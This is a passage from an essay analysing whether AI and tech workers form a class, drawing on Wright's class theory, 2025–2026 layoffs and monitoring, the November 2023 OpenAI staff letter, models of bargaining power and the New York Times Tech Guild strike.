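| Lab researcher | Chooses her own experiments and supervises nobody, but has no say in the budget or the release of the model | Semi-autonomous employee | Expert without managerial power, with a large skill rent |
| Cloud engineer | Fixes faults that a manager assigns, to the manager's deadlines, and supervises nobody | Working class, or just outside it | Expert without managerial power, with a smaller rent |
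| Team manager | Divides up the work of eight engineers, rates their performance and recommends dismissals | Manager | Expert manager, who gains from both skill and authority |

The team manager fails the condition of shared position, since he directs and disciplines other people for the owners. He would come close to meeting it if he only passed on instructions, because Wright counts a team head without real authority as working class. The cloud engineer meets the condition unless she has enough savings to live on. The researcher is the hardest to place. She has about as much freedom as Wright's example of a semi-autonomous employee, an assistant professor at an elite university, yet she cannot work without her employer's computers or decide what the company does with the results. Job titles do little to distinguish these people, because OpenAI and Anthropic call most of their technical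 employees "member of technical staff".

Wright expects people in such positions to try first to join the owners, for instance by putting part of a high salary into shares and property. AI companies make this easier by paying staff partly in equity. Owners encourage it because it ties potential opponents to them, though Wright notes that it costs the owners a great deal. People in these positions are more likely to ally with workers when employers reduce the skill, authority and independence of their jobs.

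### Layoffs, monitoring and compulsory AI

Many organisers believe that engineers are now going through what is traditionally called proletarianisation. For Wright, this means a change in the structure of jobs that draws people in contradictory locations closer to the working class. Either engineers' control over their work or the premium they earn for their skill would have to shrink, and lower morale alone would not be enough.

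*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that technology companies laid off close to 400,000 people between the start of 2025 and mid-June 2026. More than 150,000 of those layoffs came in 2026, about 27,000 a month, compared with roughly 20,000 a month in 2025. Many of the companies reported higher profits over the same period, and several gave AI as the reason for the cuts. In April 2026, more than 600 former Oracle employees signed a letter asking for better severance pay. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters, but nothing happened after the employees sent them.

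The layoffs show that technology companies can dismiss large numbers of staff, but they are weaker evidence that engineers have changed class. The total includes recruiters and sales staff, and it leaves out new hiring. A dismissed engineer who finds a similar job at similar pay within a month is in the same position as before. One who searches for a year and settles for less has lost part of her skill premium through the mechanism Schevitz describes. Such engineers exist, but a count of layoffs does not measure how common they are.

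Changes inside the workplace are more directly relevant to control. In spring 2026, Meta began recording employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, and in June the company said employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Meta also moved thousands of people to AI teams before it dismissed about a tenth of its workforce in May. Some of those moved say they label data, which is a data worker's task, though they still earn Meta salaries. Gorz accused technicians of helping employers take over the knowledge of skilled workers, whereas at Meta the employer is collecting the technicians' knowledge.

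At Google, the pressure comes partly from being told to use AI. Dan Freedman, an engineer there for 14 years and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Bansal that staff must do more work with a tool he thinks does not work. He said management now prefers speed to the careful engineering it once valued. This is one union member's account, but Berliner Gazette's *Tech Workers Against Big Tech* also describes software workers who release faulty code to meet deadlines and never find time to fix it. If managers increasingly decide which tools engineers use and how long a task may take, engineers are losing the autonomy that set them apart as "semi-autonomous employees" in Wright's first scheme. Under his second, which is based on assets and income, they have lost little as long as their pay holds up.

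So far, computing jobs still pay much more than most. The median American in a computing job earned $105,990 in May 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, while the median across all occupations was $49,500. These figures predate the latest layoffs and leave out people without a job, but a premium of more than 100 per cent could shrink considerably and still be large. High pay puts an engineer outside the working class only indirectly, by allowing her to save. Someone on the median computing salary who has rent and student debt will need an employer for most of her life, but someone who has earned several times as much for ten years may not.

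Critics also point to how few of these workers join unions. IPS Journal gives a membership rate of 1.3 per cent in American professional and technical services, against 6 per cent in the private sector. Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers' collective action at Columbia University, told Bansal that the rate in the technology industry is just under 6 per cent. The two figures for tech workers may differ because professional and technical services include law and accountancy firms and exclude many engineers who work in other industries. Either rate is poor evidence about class, since about 94 per cent of all private-sector employees in the United States are outside unions, and the warehouse pickers among them are still considered working class. Low membership matters more for the condition of organisation.

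### From professional pride to labour activism

Engineers' view of themselves has changed more clearly than their pay. The magazine Logic observes that staff at firms like Google have traditionally seen themselves as professionals, creatives or entrepreneurs. A Meta employee in London who is trying to organise a union told Bansal that until recently most colleagues considered high pay a "fair deal" for the risk of a layoff, but that this changed once the company added monitoring.

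Professional pride may itself have contributed to the change. *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025) examines why software engineers, product managers and designers began to protest over ordinary workplace issues after 2017. It uses an original data set of protests that separates social activism, such as opposition to a contract, from labour activism over pay and conditions. In a regression analysis, labour activism was more likely at a company six months to a year after employees there had taken part in social activism.

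Tan and colleagues explain the delay by extending the sociologist Rick Fantasia's finding that workers develop solidarity through conflict. Tech workers care about doing socially useful work, so they protest when their company seems to betray that purpose. Protesting unites them and brings them into conflict with management, and some then turn to their own working conditions. Mazo described a similar history to Bansal. From about 2014 to 2019, workers mostly protested over issues such as immigration policy and government contracts, and employers ignored them or retaliated. Many workers concluded that they and their managers wanted different things, and from 2019 to 2022 they increasingly formed unions, shared salary data and demanded that companies reinstate dismissed colleagues.

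The order of events supports this account but does not prove it. A new chief executive who takes military contracts in spring and cuts benefits in autumn could provoke both kinds of protest, even if the first did not contribute to the second. The evidence is also not fully independent of Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's 25 cases, which came from the Collective Action in Tech archive. Collective Action in Tech says that an ILR Review article, very probably this one, used the same archive as a primary source. Still, the finding weakens Gorz's case against professionals, because even if engineers first rebel to defend a professional privilege, they may end up making the same demands as other workers.

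For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 organisers from 28 workplaces in the United States. The interviews lasted about 90 minutes each and covered why people organised, what stood in their way and how it changed them. Many said that organising had left them disillusioned with a prestigious industry. One said that a high salary might still be "a sliver" of what the staff had produced together. Layoffs pushed some people towards unions but frightened others into silence, and one union dissolved after most employees accepted buyouts. Several interviewees, including engineers, were out of work, some for well over a year. One engineer said the company recorded every keystroke, so managers could search for anyone who had typed "union".

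Sum and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. They recruited through social media, a Tech Workers Coalition channel, an organising conference and personal contacts, so they heard from people who had already chosen to organise and who mostly called themselves tech workers. Three of the four authors had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and they held back some results that employers might use against unions. Their definition of a tech worker also includes customer support, logistics and gig workers, partly because organisers use the term broadly to build solidarity. This matters when judging whether engineers are working class, because some of the starkest hardship in the study is not theirs. A customer support worker says that many in such jobs earn about $30,000 a year, and a contractor recalls earning a third as much as the person at the opposite desk, who may well have been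 an engineer.

A change in how engineers see themselves is therefore not good evidence that their position has changed. In 2015, when few engineers thought about unions, most American employers could dismiss them at will, just as they can now. If engineers learned from conflict with management that their interests differed from the company's, they learned about a position they already held. Marx's distinction between a class in relation to capital and a class for itself depends on workers being able to share a position without recognizing it.

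People can also misjudge their own jobs. Wright's 1969 survey measured autonomy by asking employees how much freedom they had, and 46 per cent said "a lot". Wright suspected that they were comparing themselves with others in the same kind of work. An engineer who has just lost the right to choose her tools may therefore report less freedom than a caretaker who never had much. Settling the matter would require evidence on how long dismissed engineers take to find work, what they then earn, and whether those still employed can refuse a tool or a deadline. Until such evidence shows a lasting fall, it is safer to say that engineers who supervise nobody and could not live for long on their savings have met the condition of shared position all along. Their managers do not meet it, and neither does a researcher whose shares would support her for life.

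## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

Employees who hold shares in their company gain when its value rises, as its other owners do. This is the main reason to doubt that well-paid AI workers meet the second condition for a historical agent, which is having an interest opposed to the owners'. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. A sale of the employees' shares was pending at the time. OpenAI's investors also wanted Altman back, and the board did not represent them.

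### A board that investors could not remove

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to develop AI that benefits all of humanity. It needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a company in which investors could own equity while the nonprofit's board kept control. Investors and employees both had to accept that OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake" (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*).

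In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board and the board appoints the chief executive, so the people who receive the profits also have the final say. OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. The directors chose their own successors, and investors could not vote them out. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reports that venture capital firms that bought in during April 2023 received a share of future profits but no control. Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018, later testified that the organisation had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra.

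Employees had no vote either, but much of their pay was a claim on the company's profits, so they were in the same financial position as the investors.

### The five days

Many details of the crisis emerged only in spring 2026, at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company's leaders for abandoning its charitable mission. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) draws on the testimony and exhibits.

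On Thursday 16 November 2023, four directors signed a document dismissing Altman. They were McCauley, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. On Friday they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no details. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board, and he resigned that evening.

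The directors had more reasons than they gave. Sutskever had sent the other three a 52-page memo, based largely on screenshots from Murati, that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, Altman had told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Most employees knew none of this. McCauley heard reports that Altman or Brockman had telephoned some of them about an "evil coup".

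Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate his return, but the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Shortly before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research unit at the company. Microsoft promised jobs there to any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them.

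The staff letter became public on Monday. It accused the directors of lacking competence and judgement, and said the directors had told OpenAI's leadership that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the letter's demand that all the directors resign, after appointing two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd" and reinstating Altman and Brockman. Otherwise the signatories "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, a step they said they would take imminently.

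The number of signatures rose through the day. CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* reported more than 500 from roughly 770 employees, and The Decoder reported about 650. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 per cent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Murati's name came first, although her screenshots had helped bring about Altman's dismissal. Sutskever also signed, thereby demanding his own resignation from the board.

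That evening the remaining directors were still willing to test whether the staff would really quit, while investors looked into suing the board. Late on Tuesday the directors gave in and reinstated Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined. The staff had won nearly everything they asked for, though neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat at the time.

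### What the staff stood to lose

Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which investors buy their shares at a fixed price. In November 2023, a group led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital was about to buy OpenAI employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, about three times its April valuation of $29 billion. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, reported that the offer was due to end in early December, that no money had yet changed hands, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Staff had reason to worry even before the letter, because on Saturday Clark, Holmes and Victor had broken the news that the sale was at risk, in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*.

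A hypothetical engineer's finances illustrate what was at stake. She earns $300,000 a year and holds equity that was worth $1 million at the April valuation. At the $86 billion valuation, it is worth about $2.97 million, ignoring any new shares issued in between. She plans to sell a third in December and keep the rest.

| Outcome | Cash in December, before tax | Equity she still holds |
|---|---|---|
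| Altman returns and the sale goes ahead | $990,000 | $1.98 million |
| Altman stays away, most staff remain, and the valuation falls back to April's | None | $1 million |
| Altman and most of the staff go to Microsoft | None | Little or nothing |

The difference between the first two outcomes is $1.97 million, or more than six years of her salary. Microsoft had promised to match salaries, but only verbally. Wccftech, citing Business Insider interviews, reports that one employee thought Microsoft was unlikely to make up for lost equity.

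Altman drew the opposite lesson from these sums. At Davos in January 2024, he said that a mass resignation "would have torched everyone's equity", which was most of the wealth of many employees, and called their willingness to resign quite unusual (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'*). Resigning would indeed have been expensive, but signing the letter committed nobody to it, because the letter said only that staff "may choose to resign", and if the threat worked the sale would go ahead. By Monday, staying quiet was no safer for the engineer's savings than signing, since her equity would lose most of its value if enough colleagues left, whether or not she joined them. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that staff had little wish to work at Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic.

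### Why nearly everyone signed

Money explains why employees wanted the letter to succeed better than it explains why each of them signed it. One more name among 700 would hardly have affected the outcome, and the engineer could have sold her shares in December whether or not she signed. A large stake also didn't always lead people to side with Altman. Sutskever, who voted to dismiss him, had a stake that was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, and said in a deposition that he had not been worried about losing his equity.

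In The Wall Street Journal's podcast *Artificial* (2024), Hagey, who covers OpenAI for the newspaper, put loyalty first among the employees' motives. She said they found Altman inspiring and wanted to work under him on what they believed was one of the most important products in the history of technology. She added that the share sale was about to make them very rich. The two motives are hard to separate because Altman had also tripled the value of their shares in seven months.

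The board's silence strengthened the other motives. Employees knew the chief executive, and nobody would explain the accusation against him. Sutskever said in the deposition that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way, which suggests that the directors had done little to prepare for the reaction. If the directors had published some of the memo on Friday, a few signatories might have hesitated, but Murati put her name first even though she had supplied much of the evidence.

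Several first-hand accounts, including those of people with doubts about Altman, describe a fear that the company would collapse. Sutskever testified that "the company would be destroyed" if he did not change sides, according to CTech. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that Rosie Campbell, then a safety researcher, told the jury she signed because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. Toner has said that people inside the company heard they had only two options, Altman's immediate return with a new board or the company's destruction. She thinks these were never the only options. But as more people signed, the company became more likely to be destroyed if the board refused their demands.

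In Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*, Toner also says that some employees had had "terrible experiences" and feared that Altman would make their lives miserable if he stayed in power. Taylor, by then chair of OpenAI's board, replied that he was disappointed that Toner kept bringing the matter up. Some staff told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign, but pressure from colleagues explains the later signatures better than the early ones. More than 500 people signed before anyone could know that the letter would be nearly unanimous. The last hundred or so would have stood out if they had refused, and Altman might soon be their boss again.

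All these witnesses have reasons to favour their own version. Toner lost a board seat, Campbell left the company a year later, and Altman benefits if people attribute the letter to devotion. Comparing signing rates between staff with large and small stakes would help, but only 23 people are missing from the list, which is too few for a useful comparison. Nearly everyone signed, including recent hires who can have had little to sell, so cashing in was not everyone's main motive. The most plausible common motive is fear that the company would collapse, which would have meant lost savings for some and a lost project or weaker safety work for others.

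### An unaccountable board or a necessary restraint

Defenders of the letter can argue that workers overruled people who should not have decided alone. Four directors, whom neither staff nor investors could remove, dismissed the head of a 770-person company and would not say why. Sutskever himself said that the process was rushed, that the board was inexperienced, and that he had not checked Murati's claims with the other people involved. Nadella testified that it looked like "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. The new directors later commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, but OpenAI never published the full report. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the review found that the old board had acted within its discretion but without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

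Anyone who believes in democracy at work should take this argument seriously. The people who do the work have a good claim to a say in who directs it, and few elected governments have the support of 97 per cent of those they govern. But the signatories asked only for the return of their chief executive and for new directors to supervise him. They did not propose staff seats on the board, a vote on future directors, or a rule that a board must explain a dismissal.

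The opposing argument is that the staff removed the one body meant to restrain the company. The board's independence mattered only when the mission conflicted with financial interests, and everyone with a stake had agreed in writing that the mission would then take priority. The first time the directors used their power in a way that threatened those stakes, the people who held them reversed the decision within a week. Even the remark about the company's destruction, which outraged the staff who signed the letter, follows from the structure, because a board bound to benefit humanity might one day have to let its company fail. When asked about the remark in the deposition, Sutskever said he could imagine such a case in extreme circumstances, but that November 2023 was not one.

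This argument is weaker if the board was not restraining anything dangerous. Shear wrote at the time that safety was not the reason for the dismissal, and OpenAI wrote the same in its summary of the review. Toner and McCauley would answer that directors cannot judge whether a product is safe if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about it, so the question of candour came first. That is a good answer, but nobody gave it to the staff while they were deciding whether to sign.

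Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) gives the staff a smaller part and presents the crisis as a power struggle within a small Silicon Valley elite. Some of the evidence fits this view. Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter, and in text messages from that Sunday night Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the letter to the board. But Murati testified that employees had pushed for Altman's return on their own, according to Particle News. Both accounts can be true, since the 747 people who signed may have wanted what the letter demanded even if investors helped to write it.

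The 2019 structure gave OpenAI's directors the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make employees work for a successor. The employees used this leverage to force out a board that was unaccountable to them and had failed to justify the dismissal. The board was also the only part of OpenAI with a duty to put something above profit, so its removal weakened the restraint on the company's investors.

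### The three tests

The directors reversed their decision, and there is unusually good evidence that they would not otherwise have done so. On Sunday night, Murati had texted Altman that the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". They were still refusing on Monday evening and gave way a day later. The staff therefore had a check on the board, whereas Amazon's employees never showed that they could have stopped sales of facial recognition.

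The employees' leverage depended partly on Microsoft. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, credited pressure from employees for Altman's return. Hetzner agrees that the threatened exodus decided the matter, but adds that Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had forced the board to give in by guaranteeing everyone a job. Other firms were also trying to hire OpenAI's scarce researchers, so the threat did not depend wholly on Microsoft, but only Microsoft had offered to take the entire staff together with Altman. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor, and workers who want to stop a profitable project cannot expect an investor to offer them other jobs.

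OpenAI's work did not stop, because the dispute was over who would run the company, not what it would build. Mass resignation can ruin a company without slowing the technology. If the staff had carried out their threat, they would have gone on developing the same kind of AI at Microsoft.

Altman was still chief executive during the Musk trial in 2026, and no later board had tried to remove him.

### What became of the nonprofit's control

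The investors' position improved further over the next two years. OpenAI planned to free the company from the nonprofit's control. Fortune reports that it had to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. A group of former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit and signed an open letter asking state officials to keep the nonprofit in charge. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would remain in control.

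The company went ahead with the conversion in October 2025 and became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' profits. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint those directors, so on paper it could still overrule the investors. It also kept a stake worth about $200 billion by May 2026. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* puts the company's value at $850 billion, which makes that stake roughly a quarter of the company.

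In practice, nearly the same people sit on both boards. Courthouse News reports that the nonprofit had eight directors in May 2026, including Altman, and that all but one of them also served on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Any nonprofit vote to overrule the company would therefore depend on directors who also sit on the company's board. Campbell testified that she had worried as early as 2023 that the new directors had less experience with safety than their predecessors.

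Musk asked the court to undo the conversion and lost. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict also removed an obstacle to OpenAI selling shares to the public, which would give it many more owners with an interest in its profits.

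The staff letter did not call for any of this restructuring, and OpenAI's need for capital would have created pressure for it anyway. But the letter had shown later directors what to expect if they confronted the chief executive, the investors and the staff at once.

### Equity as a tie between workers and owners

The share sale went ahead after Altman's return (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*), and larger ones followed. In the tender of late 2024, current employees could sell up to $10 million of shares each, while former employees could count on selling only $2 million, according to Fortune (2024). Leaving could therefore make it harder for employees to turn their shares into cash, and OpenAI had separately used exit agreements to discourage criticism. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in a sale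 that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. They sold an average of no more than $11 million each, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, Parameter reports. The invented engineer's remaining $1.98 million would have been worth about $11.5 million at that valuation, again ignoring new shares.

These figures fit well with Wright's observation that owners use equity to tie potential opponents to themselves. Someone with $11.5 million in OpenAI shares loses over a million dollars if a safety delay or a cancelled contract lowers the company's value by a tenth. She can still argue with investors over how many shares each side gets or who may sell first, but those are disputes between owners. Her interests conflict with theirs as owners only where she cares about something that does not raise the share price.

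On the evidence of November 2023, OpenAI's staff did not meet the condition of opposed interest. They had more power over their employer than most unions gain, and they used it to restore a chief executive whom the investors also wanted. The letter is not evidence of how much power they would have had against the investors. Measuring that would require a case in which staff with valuable shares tried to block something that would make those shares worth more.

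The former employees who opposed the 2025 restructuring came closest. Some of them probably still held equity, which might well have been worth more if the company were free of the nonprofit. Holding equity evidently does not determine how everyone will act. But they had already left, so they had no labour to withhold and had to ask state officials to act for them.

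## What gives AI workers leverage and how automation changes it

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors risked losing almost everyone who could build or run the company's models, a threat few employers ever face, and they gave way the day after the staff letter became public. The third condition for a historical agent, power over production, is about how much AI workers could harm an employer by stopping work, including when investors oppose them. The weaker form of the condition requires only that a stoppage hurt the owners, while the stronger form also requires that the workers be able to run production.

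### Structural and associational power

*Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright, 2000) distinguishes "associational power", which workers gain by forming unions, parties and other collective organisations, from "structural power", which comes simply from their location in the economic system. An engineer who is the only person who understands a company's billing software has structural power even if she has never spoken to a union. Cleaners whom an employer can replace in a week have little structural power, but a union can give them associational power by supporting them during a strike and persuading other people not to take their jobs.

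In *Forces of Labor* (2003), a history of workers' movements since 1870, the sociologist Beverly Silver divides workers' structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when their labor is scarce, whether because they have rare skills, because unemployment is low, or because they can live on something other than wages. Workplace bargaining power comes from a position in a tightly integrated production process, where a stoppage at one point spreads to the rest. On a car assembly line, a few well-placed activists could halt a whole plant, and a strike at a plant that made a key part could halt the corporation.

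A change in technology can reduce one kind of workers' power and increase the other. The assembly line made many craft skills obsolete and let employers hire people with no industrial experience, so workers lost marketplace power. But it also made production easier to disrupt. Silver notes that early observers were certain mass production would destroy the labour movement, and changed their minds only after workers in those plants built unions.

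The distinction also explains why high pay is a poor measure of power over production. A salary reflects what an employer will pay to attract a worker, which depends on scarcity, but not what would happen if she stopped work for a month. The political scientist Sid Rothstein told Shook, a writer for Williams College, that tech workers earn a lot but "don't have a lot of power". He had noticed that the dot-com boom did little to protect them from mass layoffs.

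### The power of each group

Researchers at frontier labs have the most marketplace power, because their skills are rare and many own enough shares to live without a wage for years. Those shares make it easier for a researcher to walk out, but they also give her less reason to oppose the owners. Her workplace power is harder to judge, because much of her work will earn money only when the next model comes out.

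Other engineers are much less scarce after the layoffs of recent years, but some of them run services that customers use every minute. If a large cloud service fails, thousands of other businesses may have to stop as well. However, a well-designed service can run for days without anybody touching it, so a strike starts to cause harm when something breaks, and the engineers cannot choose when that will be.

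Data workers have little marketplace power, since an outsourcing firm can often hire others or move the work to another country. Labs need the workers' labels and ratings, but can usually wait a week or order them from a second contractor. A stoppage would hurt labs more just before a deadline, or if workers at several contractors stopped together. A joint stoppage like that would take a lot of associational power.

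Electricians and other skilled builders have the most leverage in theory. They are scarce, many belong to unions, and they could delay the whole industry. But they earn their living from its expansion, so the workers best placed to stop the building of AI have the least reason to want to. This is an especially clear example of Cohen's distinction between motive and capacity.

### The employer's choice

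Structural power matters in a dispute only if it changes what management decides. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) borrows a definition of bargaining power from the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, in which a side is strong if it can impose heavy losses on its opponent when talks break down, while avoiding or bearing its own. This implies that management gives way when its expected loss from the workers' action exceeds the value of the decision they oppose. The expected loss is the probability that they will act multiplied by the harm if they do.

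Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers wants to sign a contract that would bring in $200 million of profit. Four hundred of the researchers say they will resign if it signs, and management thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they mean it. If they left, the lab's next model would come out 12 weeks late, and each week of delay would cost $50 million. The expected cost of signing is 0.5 × 12 × $50 million, or $300 million, which is more than the contract would bring in, so the lab drops it.

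Changing any one of three inputs reverses the result.

| Case | Expected cost of the action | Value of signing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $300 million | $200 million | Gives way |
| Replacements can do half of the lost work, so the delay is 6 weeks | $150 million | $200 million | Signs |
| The 400 work mostly on distant projects, so the delay is 4 weeks | $100 million | $200 million | Signs |
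| A rival will take the contract, and with it later business worth $150 million to the lab | $300 million | $350 million | Signs |

The researchers' position is less secure than the starting case suggests. If management sees even odds that they will leave, their threat works only if leaving would cause a delay of more than eight weeks, so it fails once replacements can do more than a third of the work. The researchers can improve their chances by making the threat more credible. If management were certain they would leave, a delay of just over four weeks would be enough.

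Competition from a rival lab affects both sides of the calculation. In the example, it raises the value of signing, since the lab would otherwise lose future business as well as the contract. But if the rival's model is nearly as good, each week of delay also becomes more expensive. A rival that is hiring makes a threat to resign more believable, as Microsoft's offer did for OpenAI's staff. Workers who want to stay in the industry, even at another firm, may therefore gain from competition. Those who want nobody to do the work have a harder task, because the customer can go to the rival even if their own employer gives way.

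The rule leaves out some things that managers care about. A company may refuse a small concession because it expects ten more demands to follow. It may also prepare for the next dispute by training substitutes or spreading knowledge among more people, so that any future action does less damage. Both sides also have to guess, because management does not know how many people will actually leave and the staff seldom know what a week of delay costs the company.

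### Scarce talent and shared norms

Soon after Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract, Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave two reasons why AI researchers and engineers had won such disputes. Employers needed more of them than they could find, and the researchers shared a professional culture that helped them act together.

In a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" and said there were not enough of them to go around. AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. Estimates of the number of specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, depending on who counted as one.

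Belfield explains the second reason using the idea of an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about their subject, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Nuclear scientists and strategists formed one that helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. AI researchers attended the same few conferences and published on the same sites, which allowed a campaign to spread from one employer to another. In April 2018, fifty of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre it shared with an arms company. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on autonomous weapons. None of this required a union. The signatories did not need to work at KAIST either, since researchers elsewhere could refuse to collaborate with it.

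Belfield then examines five factors that affect bargaining power and finds four favourable to workers. The companies' products needed continual maintenance, and many of the companies depended on consumers' goodwill. They relied on skilled people who were hard to replace. Demand for those people exceeded supply, and they seemed willing to act. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of tech workers in general. The fifth factor, the structure of bargaining, was unfavourable because few workers had a union and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

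He cautioned that universities were training more specialists, which would weaken the position of existing ones unless demand grew as fast, and that newcomers who had not attended the same small conferences might not share the same norms. Both concerns turned out to be reasonable, but he treated AI workers as a single community, and the labour market divided. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, demand for the best-known researchers exceeded supply by so much that some could command pay packages worth a billion dollars. Most other technology workers became easier to replace.

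JS Tan, a former Microsoft engineer and co-author of two studies discussed earlier, dates the change to about 2022. Tan told Blanc (2026), in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, that higher interest rates made employers less willing to spend on salaries and perks. Tan added that many employers also wanted to end staff unrest, and chose to dismiss AI ethics teams, diversity staff and content moderators. An essay from the LPE Project, a network of scholars of law and political economy, likewise argues that technology leaders moved to the political right because they wanted more power over their workers.

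Layoffs alone do not prove that motive, since companies that had overhired in a boom would have dismissed some workers anyway. Cutting ethics teams fits Tan's account better, though these teams are also an obvious target for a manager who only wants to save money. Organising declined, whatever the employers intended. Clarissa Redwine, who helped organise the union at the fundraising site Kickstarter, told Blanc that tech organising reached perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, and that most new organising since then has been about AI.

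Changes in professional norms are harder to track. In 2020 a researcher could know many of the people whose opinion mattered in her field. A lab with 5,000 employees recruits from far beyond that circle, and its staff may have joined because they admire its products or expect its shares to rise. They might be less willing to leave over a harmful project than Belfield's survey found, or publicity about AI's dangers might have made them more willing. Repeating the survey at the frontier labs would help settle this.

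### The election-day strike

Tan and Redwine's book *Against Tech Oligarchy* (2026) makes a more basic objection to the view that skilled staff have leverage. Factory workers know that production and profit stop if they leave the assembly line, but workers in technology companies often do not know what would stop if they left. Tan and Redwine both spent years trying to organise the industry by conventional union methods, so they are criticising an approach they used to promote. Collective Action in Tech reports that Kickstarter fired Redwine for her part in its union campaign.

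Their main example is the New York Times Tech Guild, a union of nearly 700 engineers, designers, analysts and product managers who run the newspaper's website and apps. Most of them are not AI workers, but much of their work resembles that of engineers at an AI company. After two and a half years of talks without a contract, 95 per cent of those voting authorised a strike. The guild walked out on 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election, when the site would have some of its heaviest traffic. According to The Nation (2024), the union said about half of its members worked directly on important election programs.

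The site had no major outages and most election features seemed to work, according to The Objective (2024), which covers journalism. About 400 people kept the technology going, including contractors and an estimated 100 union members who crossed the picket line. The union said in TheWrap's *New York Times Tech Workers End Strike Without Deal* (2024) that apps loaded slowly, that emails went out with hundreds of thousands of broken links, and that the "needle", a dial showing the live forecast of the result, was not live on election night. The Objective says that the members who crossed the picket line made sure the needle went up. Semafor reports that one of the newspaper's analysts had warned readers beforehand that it would probably not be fully functional, so the two sides may have had different ideas of a working needle.

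After eight days the staff went back to work without a contract. Two executives told them that the strike had failed and had cost each participant 2.3 per cent of annual pay, or more than $3,500 on average, which implies average pay of about $150,000. Tan concludes that a strike with high participation, on the most important day of the year, can have almost no effect on a technology company's income.

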